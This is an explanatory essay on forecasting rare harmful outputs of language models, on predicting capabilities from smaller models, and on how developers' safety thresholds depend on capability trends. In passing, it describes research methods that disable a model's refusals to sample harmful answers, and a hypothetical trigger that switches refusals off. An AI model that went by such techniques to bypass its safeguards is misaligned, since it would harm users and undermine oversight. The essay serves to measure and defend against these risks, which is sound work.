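If a model refuses a query but would answer it harmfully one time in a hundred, the refusal is a near miss, and a developer can measure that probability. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's answer shows a given behaviour, such as explaining how to make a dangerous chemical. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in a large deployment.

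They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, the highest of many independent values follows one of three forms under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, in which the share of queries above a high score s falls exponentially:

log P(ψ > s) ≈ a · s + b, where a is negative.

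They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Under this fit, one query in n scores above −(log n + b)/a. Converting that score back to a probability gives the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

This law is easier to see if we write p as 10^(−k), because each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies k by the same factor. Suppose the line fitted to 1,000 test queries gives k = 6 for one query in 100 and k = 4 for one in 1,000. The factor is 2/3, and the forecast continues as follows.

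| Number of queries | k | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all the queries, which can be high even if each query is unlikely to elicit one.

They tested the method on Claude models with questions about 19 chemical and biological topics, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for as many as 90,000. In most of these tests, the behaviour was one specific harmful sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% of forecasts probably missed by more than three orders of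 magnitude on average. A bell curve fitted to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method. Of the method's forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

Jones and colleagues write that they do not study changes in the distribution of queries, "only shifts in the total number of queries". They hope that past queries will often be representative of future ones, but note that users may find new applications and attackers may adapt.

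### A trigger missing from the tests

The forecast assumes that the highest scores in the test already follow the law that governs much rarer queries. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, divide this regularity assumption into two parts. The line must stay nearly straight up to the deployment's scale, and the test must include the kinds of query that will be riskiest in deployment.

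Suppose one query in 20,000 contains text in an obsolete file format that disables the model's refusals, raising its elicitation probability to 90%. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing no such query. If it contains none, the ten highest scores are the same as they would have been without the trigger, so the forecast for 100,000 queries is still 1.7%. But 100,000 real queries contain about five with the trigger on average, and there is a 99% chance of at least one, in which case the true maximum is 90%.

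The rule of three still holds in this example. After 1,000 clean tests, it gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, or 300 failures in 100,000 queries, and the trigger causes only four or five. This bound is much looser, but it doesn't depend on the shape of the tail. The rule also fails if the trigger can't occur in the tests, for instance because it is a date after the model's release.

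A small total variation distance doesn't protect against such a trigger. In the example, the trigger changes the distribution of queries by only 0.00005 in total variation distance. This limits the rise in the average failure rate to 0.005 percentage points but doesn't limit the highest elicitation probability. Schwarzer and Niekum prove a similar result for other measures of distance. The extreme scores of two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart in a large enough deployment, however close the distributions are.

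They also tested the forecast on real chatbot prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues had generated the queries for each topic from a single instruction, which may have made their tails more regular. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, likewise suggest that the law may be more a property of the prompts than of the model's outputs.

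Schwarzer and Niekum proposed changing the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split the training tasks into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. But the new tasks were the same kinds of tasks as those used in training, so the result doesn't show that the method would help with an unknown trigger.

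### Faster estimates of rare failures

Measuring how often a prompt elicits a harmful answer takes many samples when such answers are rare. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed by modifying the model's internal activations to produce an unsafe version, which gives harmful answers more often. They sample from this version and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. If the unsafe version gives an answer 20% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each occurrence counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model.

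These estimates also show how sharply risk can change between similar inputs. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had a 0.000013% chance of giving a harmful answer. The worst of 25 rewordings with the same meaning raised it to 28%. Angell and colleagues could still use 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both parts, and the prediction didn't have to cover any new kind of request.

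Pernice and Aranguri instead blend a model with a version whose refusals have been disabled. They measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request, fit a straight line to the logarithms of these rates, and extend it to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, this method was as accurate as ordinary sampling at identifying requests the model would occasionally fulfil, and it used up to 30 times fewer samples. They caution that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

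In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare failures in steps. They keep the prompts with the worst results, look for worse ones nearby, and repeat. If each of three steps keeps the worst tenth, and a fifth of the final prompts cause a severe failure, the estimated probability is 0.1³ · 0.2, or 0.02%. They used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. The probabilities are for an artificial distribution of prompts, and they warn against reading them as rates in deployment. The search also relies on milder failures that lead towards severe ones, so it could easily miss a trigger that turns an ordinary answer directly into a severe failure.

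## Predicting what larger models can do from smaller ones

Testing can bound a model's failures only once the model exists, so a developer planning a larger model must test smaller ones and assume that abilities change gradually with scale. Most forecasts assume that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts unseen text, falls smoothly as models grow, and that performance on a task is a smooth function of that loss. The evidence for the first assumption is much stronger, but forecasting dangerous abilities requires both.

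### The loss curve

For a model with N parameters (adjustable weights) trained on D tokens (words or parts of words), the usual scaling law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Researchers estimate the five constants from small models. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. If a developer divides the computing budget between N and D in the best way, the part of the loss above E shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in compute. (A forecast by calendar date needs a further premise about how quickly compute and training methods improve.)

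*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found no consensus on how far a scaling law stays accurate beyond the data it was fitted to. Most of those papers used only models with fewer than a billion parameters.

Laws fitted to small models can predict larger ones well, but only with a lot of care. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. They also varied the hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. No law was visible when they tried only 4 or 16 configurations at each size, but with 256 the law was accurate. Small models are more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so a developer who tunes too little may mistake the effect of bad settings for a bend in the curve.

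The forecasts became unreliable further from the data. Laws fitted to separate samples of runs agreed at the sizes tested but diverged beyond them, mainly because their estimates of E differed. Two made-up curves that behave this way are A = 1.5 + 2 · 0.8^k and B = 1.8 + 1.7 · 0.76^k, where k is the number of tenfold increases in compute.

| Compute, relative to the smallest model | Loss on curve A | Loss on curve B |
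|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 3.10 | 3.09 |
| 100 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| 1,000 | 2.52 | 2.55 |
| 100,000 | 2.16 | 2.23 |

A developer with data from only the three smallest models can't tell which curve is right, and even the small difference in the last row can matter. Suppose accuracy on some task rises steadily from 5% to 55% as the loss falls from 2.25 to 2.15. Curve A then forecasts an accuracy of 52%, and curve B forecasts 14%. The slope of accuracy against loss multiplies any error in the predicted loss, so a small error in the loss can produce a large error in the predicted accuracy.

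### The emergence dispute

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance but larger ones suddenly beat it. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. On a test of simple arithmetic, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the jump at 68 billion.

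Results that stayed flat as models grew had already misled people. On Word in Context, which tests whether a model understands a word's meaning in a given sentence, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one example. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters, without the changes they had proposed.

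*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a model gets each of a task's n steps right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability p^n. The table shows this for ten steps.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all ten right |
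|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

On a task with ten independent steps that must all be correct, raising per-step accuracy from 0.7 to 0.95 lifts the success rate from 3% to 60%. The curve is smooth but gets steeper. One more percentage point of per-step accuracy adds about 0.4 points of success at 0.7, and about 6 points at 0.95. A test with few questions will probably miss the early part of the curve. A model with a per-step accuracy of 0.5 has a 91% chance of failing all the questions in a 100-question test, and so of scoring the same as a model with no ability at all.

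The evidence for this account was strong. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures. One required the output to match the target exactly, and the other gave credit only if the correct option had the highest probability. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted how many digits GPT-3 got wrong in arithmetic problems, performance improved gradually with model size. When they kept the strict measure but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

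Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the probability of the correct answer was already improving at model sizes where accuracy was flat. But they considered the scoring method an incomplete explanation for emergence, because emergence also occurred on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps that could earn partial credit. They also pointed out that the improving probabilities didn't show at what scale accuracy would start to improve.

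That second objection has held up well. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that forecasting performance on multiple-choice tests also requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose three models of increasing size assign probabilities of 2%, 4% and 8% to the correct option, and 3%, 5% and 7% to the most likely wrong option. Only the largest model answers correctly. If it had given the wrong option 9%, it would have failed too, even though the correct option's probability had risen just as smoothly.

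For about 90% of the questions in a school science set, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75. When the researchers compared the correct answer with the other options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. The correlation weakened further when they measured accuracy. The Brier score, a continuous measure that had removed apparent jumps in the 2023 paper, did not restore it. So a smoother measure can remove a jump from a graph without making a larger model's results predictable.

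### When the harm is all-or-nothing

After the 2023 paper, Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that people could perhaps stop worrying about emergent abilities. According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists replied that the paper did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

For safety, the right measure depends on how the harm happens. Suppose the ten steps are the stages of a break-in to a hospital's computer network, and a mistake at any stage alerts the defenders. The hospital is harmed only if all ten stages succeed, so the all-or-nothing score tracks the harm. Raising the success rate per step from 0.7 to 0.95 makes the attacker 21 times as likely to succeed, even if the scoring gives partial credit for failed break-ins.

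Partial credit can give developers advance warning. A developer who has measured a per-step accuracy of 0.7 in one model and 0.8 in the next can calculate the chance of a complete break-in at 0.95 before any model reaches that accuracy. But the calculation depends on details that the developer may get wrong. If the attacker can retry each failed step once without being noticed, the same model's per-step accuracy rises from 0.7 to 0.91, and the chance of a complete break-in rises to 39%. The formula also assumes that steps fail independently, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true of real models.

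### Training runs that split into two groups

Under the mirage argument, models improve gradually and only their scores jump. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found jumps in the models too. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size they trained 200 models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data.

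At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned to add longer numbers and those that hadn't. As models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from low accuracy to high. The split remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. There was also a true threshold at three layers or two attention heads per layer, where successful runs first appeared abruptly, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

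Training a large language model 80 times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset part of its final layers at random and continued its training, once for each of 80 seeds. When a tenth of the new data came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the resulting models fell into two groups. One group scored close to 0% because it never learned the answer format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. This split did not appear in the training loss, whose values across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the format consistently.

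These are small or partly reset models, and answering in the right format is a modest skill. If the pattern holds for larger ones, it undermines the usual practice of training one model per size. Suppose a model's chance of acquiring some dangerous skill is 10%, 20%, 40% and 70% at four successive sizes. A developer who trains one model at each of the first three sizes has a 43% chance of seeing the skill in none of them, and might conclude that it is far off even though the next model has a 70% chance of having it.

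### Many small jumps in a smooth loss

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) offers an explanation of what changes inside a model at such a jump. When a language model processes a token, its attention heads set how much weight each earlier token gets. The study examined Pythia models, a family with public checkpoints from throughout training, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size.

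One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At the smaller sizes, some seeds never learned it, but all ten did at 160 million parameters and above. Within a single run, the probability of the correct next number stayed very low, then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. Around the same time, some attention heads went from attending almost evenly across tokens to concentrating on the ones needed for copying.

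To test whether the attention patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues copied the patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after it into the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the improvement. The measure was a probability, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump. However, the change may have been gradual between checkpoints, which were up to 1,000 training steps apart, but still less than 1% of the full run.

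They then trained a one-layer model on an artificial task with 16 output bits, each depending on three input bits. The loss stayed flat for long periods, with sharp drops in between. The drop they examined closely came when two heads together learned which inputs one of the output bits depended on. When they nudged the attention towards the right inputs from the start, the plateaus disappeared and the model learned almost at once.

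These results fit an earlier hypothesis that the total loss looks smooth because it combines many small, abrupt improvements. If a model learned 10,000 separate skills at random moments, and each lowered its loss by 0.0001, the graph would show a steady decline of 1.0, and no one could pick out the step at which the model learned any particular skill. On this view, abrupt learning would produce a smooth loss curve, so the curve is no evidence that individual abilities arrive gradually. The direct evidence covers only elementary tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters, and the researchers say it remains open whether more sophisticated abilities behave the same way.

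Average benchmark accuracy can be stable across training runs while individual abilities vary. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at the same five sizes and found that accuracy on standard benchmarks was generally consistent. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, and in both the loss had spiked during training. But the seeds agreed only moderately on which questions they answered correctly, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A stable average over hundreds of questions therefore gives little reassurance to a safety team worried about one specific ability.

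### How often tasks follow the loss

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how common a smooth relation between loss and task performance is. They returned to 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. In the best case, performance y follows the loss x according to a formula such as

y = a · e^(cx) + b,

which is a straight line once the loss has been transformed. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, fitted such a line closely. On the other 28, performance fell with scale, changed direction, was too noisy to extrapolate, showed no trend or broke through suddenly.

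The 39% describes one set of models and tasks, so it isn't the probability that a new task will scale smoothly. Whether a task scales smoothly can also depend on how the experiment is set up. On a test of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used more answer options. On a test of yes-or-no questions, performance showed no trend among models with similar losses but did show one over a wider range of losses. Forecasters therefore can't assume that a smooth curve from someone else's experiment will appear in their own.

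A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of web text. One collection seemed better on a conversational question-answering test when they measured loss on ordinary web pages, but the other seemed better when they measured it on computer code.

The relation is most reliable when the training data stay fixed. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints and changed one part of the training recipe at a time. Changing the pretraining data substantially shifted the curve that links training loss to loss on test questions, while changing the architecture, tokenizer or model size barely moved it. Lourie and colleagues build their method for small-scale experiments on this result. They treat models with equal loss as equally capable if the data are the same, and warn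 that changing the data breaks this correspondence.

That condition is hard to meet. A developer who adds scientific papers to the next model's training data could make the model much better at chemistry while barely changing its overall loss. Even keeping the data fixed may not be enough. Zhao and colleagues' 80 Qwen runs used the same data mixture and had similar training losses, yet some learned the exam format and others did not. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also measured the loss on correct answers, so their curves leave out the wrong answers that make accuracy hard to predict.

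Most released models also go through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant or an agent. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that this stage often brings out latent abilities, so models with similar training compute can differ widely. A forecast from pretraining loss alone does not account for that difference.

### Checking the curve

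If the data and methods stay the same, a smooth loss curve is good evidence about the loss of a model somewhat larger than those already trained. It can also support a forecast of average scores on tasks where scores have followed the loss so far. It does not show that an ability missing from the current model will also be missing from the next one, so a developer needs evidence about the ability itself to predict that.

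Training several seeds at each size shows whether the results split into groups. The developer can then forecast the share of successful runs separately from how well a successful run performs, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. Extra seeds take little compute for tiny models, but ten runs at a tenth of the planned compute use as much as the planned model. Even if all ten fail, they can't rule out a 26% chance of success, by the same calculation as for ten clean tests.

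Partial-credit measures can reveal progress while the success rate is still close to zero. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two related methods from 2024. PassUntil measures success rates finely enough to detect very small ones, and the other method finetunes small models on the task so that the ability appears at a smaller scale. A rising partial score is a useful warning, but a flat score is only weak evidence that the ability won't appear in larger models, since in the Pythia models the probability of the correct answer stayed very low until just before performance jumped.

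Researchers may sometimes be able to watch for an internal precursor of an ability instead. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer models and found that a certain attention pattern formed a median of 975 steps before the models learned to copy repeated text. But in an artificial language that rewarded the same pattern for another reason, the pattern also appeared in all ten runs where the model had no way of learning to copy. These models are tiny, and the method works only for abilities whose precursor someone has already identified.

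The most direct check is to fit the curve without the largest trained models and see whether it predicts their performance. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) did this for tasks on which small models score close to zero. They gave the models hints, such as the first part of a worked solution, and found that accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help. They then fitted one law to model size and hint level together. If half a solution helps a model as much as a hundredfold increase in compute, and a small model scores 30% with that help, the law predicts that a model with a hundred times the compute will score 30% without help.

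One version of the method used models trained with at most 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to forecast how a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute would score on grade-school mathematics problems. The forecast was within three percentage points of the true score of 25.9%, while an ordinary scaling law's forecast was 13 points too low. Across several model families and benchmarks, the method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

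This is a large improvement, and van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that such laws could help safety teams anticipate dangerous capabilities. The method makes its own smoothness assumption, that a given hint is equivalent to the same increase in scale for small models as for large ones. This was roughly true in their data, though more so for some model families than for others. The largest model in the mathematics test came from a single training run, so the result can't show how much other seeds would have differed. The hints also require worked solutions or a stronger model. Someone has to choose the task in advance, and Wei and colleagues point out that we probably don't know all the tasks that language models can already perform when prompted.

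## Capability trends over time and the safety thresholds built on them

Forecasts from smaller models help developers guess what the next model will be able to do. Developers' safety frameworks also depend on a guess about how far capability can rise between tests. Pretraining loss at OpenAI fell slowly for years and then much faster from early 2026, so a safety margin that once looked ample could have become too small within weeks.

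### Test intervals and margins

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for, when it tests, and what it does if it finds one. Early versions specified how often to test. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. (Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so a method that halves the compute needed for a result counts as a doubling.) Anthropic aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute between its warning threshold and the dangerous level. Its 2024 revision kept the fourfold interval but replaced the three months with six months' worth of progress in fine-tuning and similar methods. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning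 progress. Its tests were meant to warn if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round. Both companies have since revised their frameworks, so these numbers illustrate the design rather than the current rules.

The premise is that capability will not cross the margin between one test and the next, or before the developer has finished responding to the second test. This is again the condition r · (Δ + τ) < m, where r is the rate of progress, Δ is the interval between tests, τ is the response time and m is the margin.

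Under Anthropic's 2023 numbers, a test is due after three months or a fourfold increase in effective compute, whichever comes first. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it rises 1.8-fold in the three months between tests, and the rest of the sixfold margin lasts another six months. If it grows a thousandfold a year, the fourfold increase takes 2.4 months, and the remaining factor of 1.5 lasts three weeks. Faster progress shortens the time between tests that are scheduled by compute growth, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to install better security.

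A schedule tied only to raw compute would be worse, because it would miss progress that comes from better algorithms. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, far below outside estimates. Better algorithms had contributed more than outsiders assumed.

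OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets separate "High" thresholds for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In 2025 OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed test results for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini and decided that neither reached any of the three thresholds. For gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI first fine-tuned it the way an attacker might, and the group still placed it below High for biological, chemical and cyber risk. Testing a fine-tuned version builds in some margin, because it measures what the model could do after further training, at least of the kind the testers tried.

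A safety margin helps only with the quantity the tests measure. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff with limited internal access to a model trained for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests. A wider margin on the old tests would probably have given no warning of these failures.

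### A bend in OpenAI's loss curve

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses a short example to explain how researchers compute pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. They give the model the words "I really like" and look up the probability it assigned to the actual next word, "chocolate". They do this for every token in a text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. At a loss of 0.90, the typical probability of the correct token is about 41%, and at 0.87 it is about 42%.

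In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reported this number for the company's base models, all measured on one fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, analysed the 13 models trained since GPT-3.5 and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fit, and METR's range is roughly four to ten (Techkoll, 2026, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*).

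Suppose a developer set an alarm 0.03 above the loss at which it expected danger. The table shows how long that margin lasts at the two fitted rates, and at four and ten times the early rate, which are the ends of METR's range.

| Fall in loss per year | How long a margin of 0.03 lasts |
|---|---|
| 0.022 (before February 2026) | 16 months |
| 0.088 (four times as fast) | 4 months |
| 0.156 (after February 2026) | 2.3 months |
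| 0.22 (ten times as fast) | 1.6 months |

In 2025 this developer could have tested once a year and still had four months to respond. After the break, the margin would have run out in ten weeks, up to ten months before the next test. The two fitted lines meet at the breakpoint, so loss is continuous and even satisfies a Lipschitz condition in time. The developer's mistake would have been to use the Lipschitz constant from the years before the break.

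The chart runs by calendar date, so it gives little evidence of what caused the bend. A company that suddenly spent more on pretraining would produce the same bend as one that had found better methods. Raschka would therefore like to see loss plotted against training compute.

### Explanations for the bend

AI systems may now do enough of the research to speed it up. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa (2026) argues from this figure, in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, that under standard economic assumptions coding agents alone have more than doubled what an individual researcher achieves. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, agrees that researchers have become noticeably more productive but thinks the gain is probably too small to cause a large acceleration. Even a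 doubling would probably not produce a sevenfold change in slope on its own.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks a backlog of research is the leading explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, described the model Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The gap of five or six months to the next big model would also fit the usual length of a very large training run.

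Suppose research makes possible the same reduction in loss, g, every year, but over four years two years' worth of it fails to reach the models. Loss then falls by only g/2 a year. If the backlog reaches the models over the next nine months, along with the progress made in those months, loss falls by 2.75g in that time, or about 3.7g a year. That is about 7.3 times the earlier rate, even though research never sped up.

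If the backlog explanation is right, loss should fall by g a year, or about 0.04, once the backlog is used up, and the 0.03 margin would then last about eight months. If AI-driven research is the cause, the curve should stay steep or steepen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. The curve had therefore not yet flattened, but one more model isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

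Mowshowitz also reports doubts about the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small. Another concern is that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the rule for cutting text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict. If the new tokens were 3% longer, a loss of 0.90 would rise by about 0.027 even if the model's ability stayed the same, which would hide more than a year of progress at the early rate. The flat stretch would then look flatter than it was, but the steep fall after February 2026 would remain. Mowshowitz doubts that the whole pattern is an artefact, and on this evidence that seems right.

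Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. This somewhat supports the backlog explanation, since a company without a backlog would have a curve that bends less. But the two companies measure loss on different text, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

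*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running thread begun in 2024, reports that OpenAI's capability scores began rising roughly twice as fast in 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. An observer who follows whichever company is in front may think the whole industry accelerated twice, although each company accelerated only once. A developer that bases its safety margins on the industry's trend could therefore overestimate or underestimate its own rate of progress.

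### Similar loss, different capability

Pachocki published the data to propose that developers agree on a series of thresholds, defined by loss together with other measures. Each company would stop at each threshold until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. One practical advantage of using loss is that, as Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, it has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss is also directly relevant to one safety problem, since OpenAI's researchers found that base models with lower loss reason better without writing out their steps.

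Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to it as the basis for a limit because it measures the raw pretrained model. It barely reflects reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve science problems and write code. The table gives the figures that Faisal reports from Kaplan's essay. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number.

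| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.903 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.903 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.903 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the score rose by 10 points while the loss fell by 0.027, or about 370 points per unit of loss. From GPT-4o to o3, it rose by 22 points while the loss changed by at most 0.002, or at least 11,000 points per unit. A Lipschitz constant fitted to models that differ only in pretraining therefore no longer holds once reinforcement learning varies too. A danger threshold needs an upper bound on capability, but Kaplan concludes that loss can give only a likely lower bound.

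Kaplan also expects a limit on loss to give developers a reason to pretrain smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Developers could also spend the waiting time looking for better training methods. Kaplan instead proposes scoring models on a capability index after all their training, testing whether they can evade monitors, and tracking how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the measurements.

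The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Pachocki never proposed using loss alone and Kaplan supports publishing loss. But a capability index is harder to maintain, because as models approach the maximum score on its benchmarks, someone has to choose new ones and decide how much each should count.

### Jumps in level and changes in slope

If capability moves ahead of its trend, it may have jumped to a higher level and then continued to grow at the old rate, or it may have started growing faster. A jump uses up part of the safety margin once, while faster growth makes every later interval between evaluations too long.

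In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four capability measures and checked how well each curve predicted later models' results. On three of the measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizons, the best description was one straight line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, an index of unusual machine-learning tasks on which models get few attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it covered only about a year of models from before the change. The three measures that accelerated are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so other abilities may have sped up less.

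Epoch AI estimates the two rates at 6 and 14 ECI points a year. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, and o1-mini scored 136.6, compared with 130.0 for the best model of that June. Subtracting the progress expected over the summer leaves a jump of about 5 points.

Suppose a developer has a 10-point margin, tests every six months and needs three months to respond. In the worst case, capability can rise for nine months before the response takes effect.

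| What happens just after a test | Rise in nine months | Does the margin hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Progress continues at 6 points a year | 4.5 | Yes |
| A jump of 5 points, then 6 a year | 9.5 | Barely |
| No jump, but 14 points a year | 10.5 | No |
| A jump of 5 points, then 14 a year | 15.5 | No |

The developer can't easily tell a jump from a faster trend while the difference still matters. After six months, the jump alone would have added 8 points and the faster trend alone 7, a difference well within the error of the index. After seven and a half months, both would give the same score. The developer needs scores from several models, spread over time, to tell the two apart.

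The dispute over Claude Mythos, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, is partly of this kind. METR drew a line rising 29 points a year through the scores of Anthropic's models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone, so both sides accept some change in slope and disagree about how much. Either account is possible, because there are so few points and most of the underlying data is confidential.

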